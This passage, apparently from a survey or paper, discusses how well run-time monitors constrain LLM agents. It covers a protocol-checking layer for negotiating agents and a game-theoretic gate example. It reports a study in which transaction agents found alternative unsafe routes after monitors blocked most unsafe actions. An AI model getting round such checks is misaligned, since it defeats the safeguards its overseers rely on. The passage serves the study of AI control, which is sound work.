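The evidence on how much monitors help is thin. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found run-time monitoring to be the most mature way to enforce safety rules, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of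 most main findings in this field at their lowest level.

Albayaydh and Zhao built a layer for negotiation that checks each message against the protocol's rules before the other agent receives it. It made outcomes less variable with both models they tested. Such a layer can enforce the order of offers and replies, but it does not make an agent bid its true value.

A monitor that can block actions changes the game, so it belongs in the model. Suppose a gate at the corridor entrance admits only one robot at a time. If both go, it admits the robot that did not make the last delivery, or agent 1 if neither has delivered yet, and the other has to wait. The robots can no longer crash, whatever their goals and strategies. A robot that always goes delivers at least once every two rounds, so each can secure its goal, and both deliver forever in every equilibrium. Preventing crashes now depends only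 on the gate working and the robots having no way around it, but the result that both deliver forever still depends on both wanting to do so.
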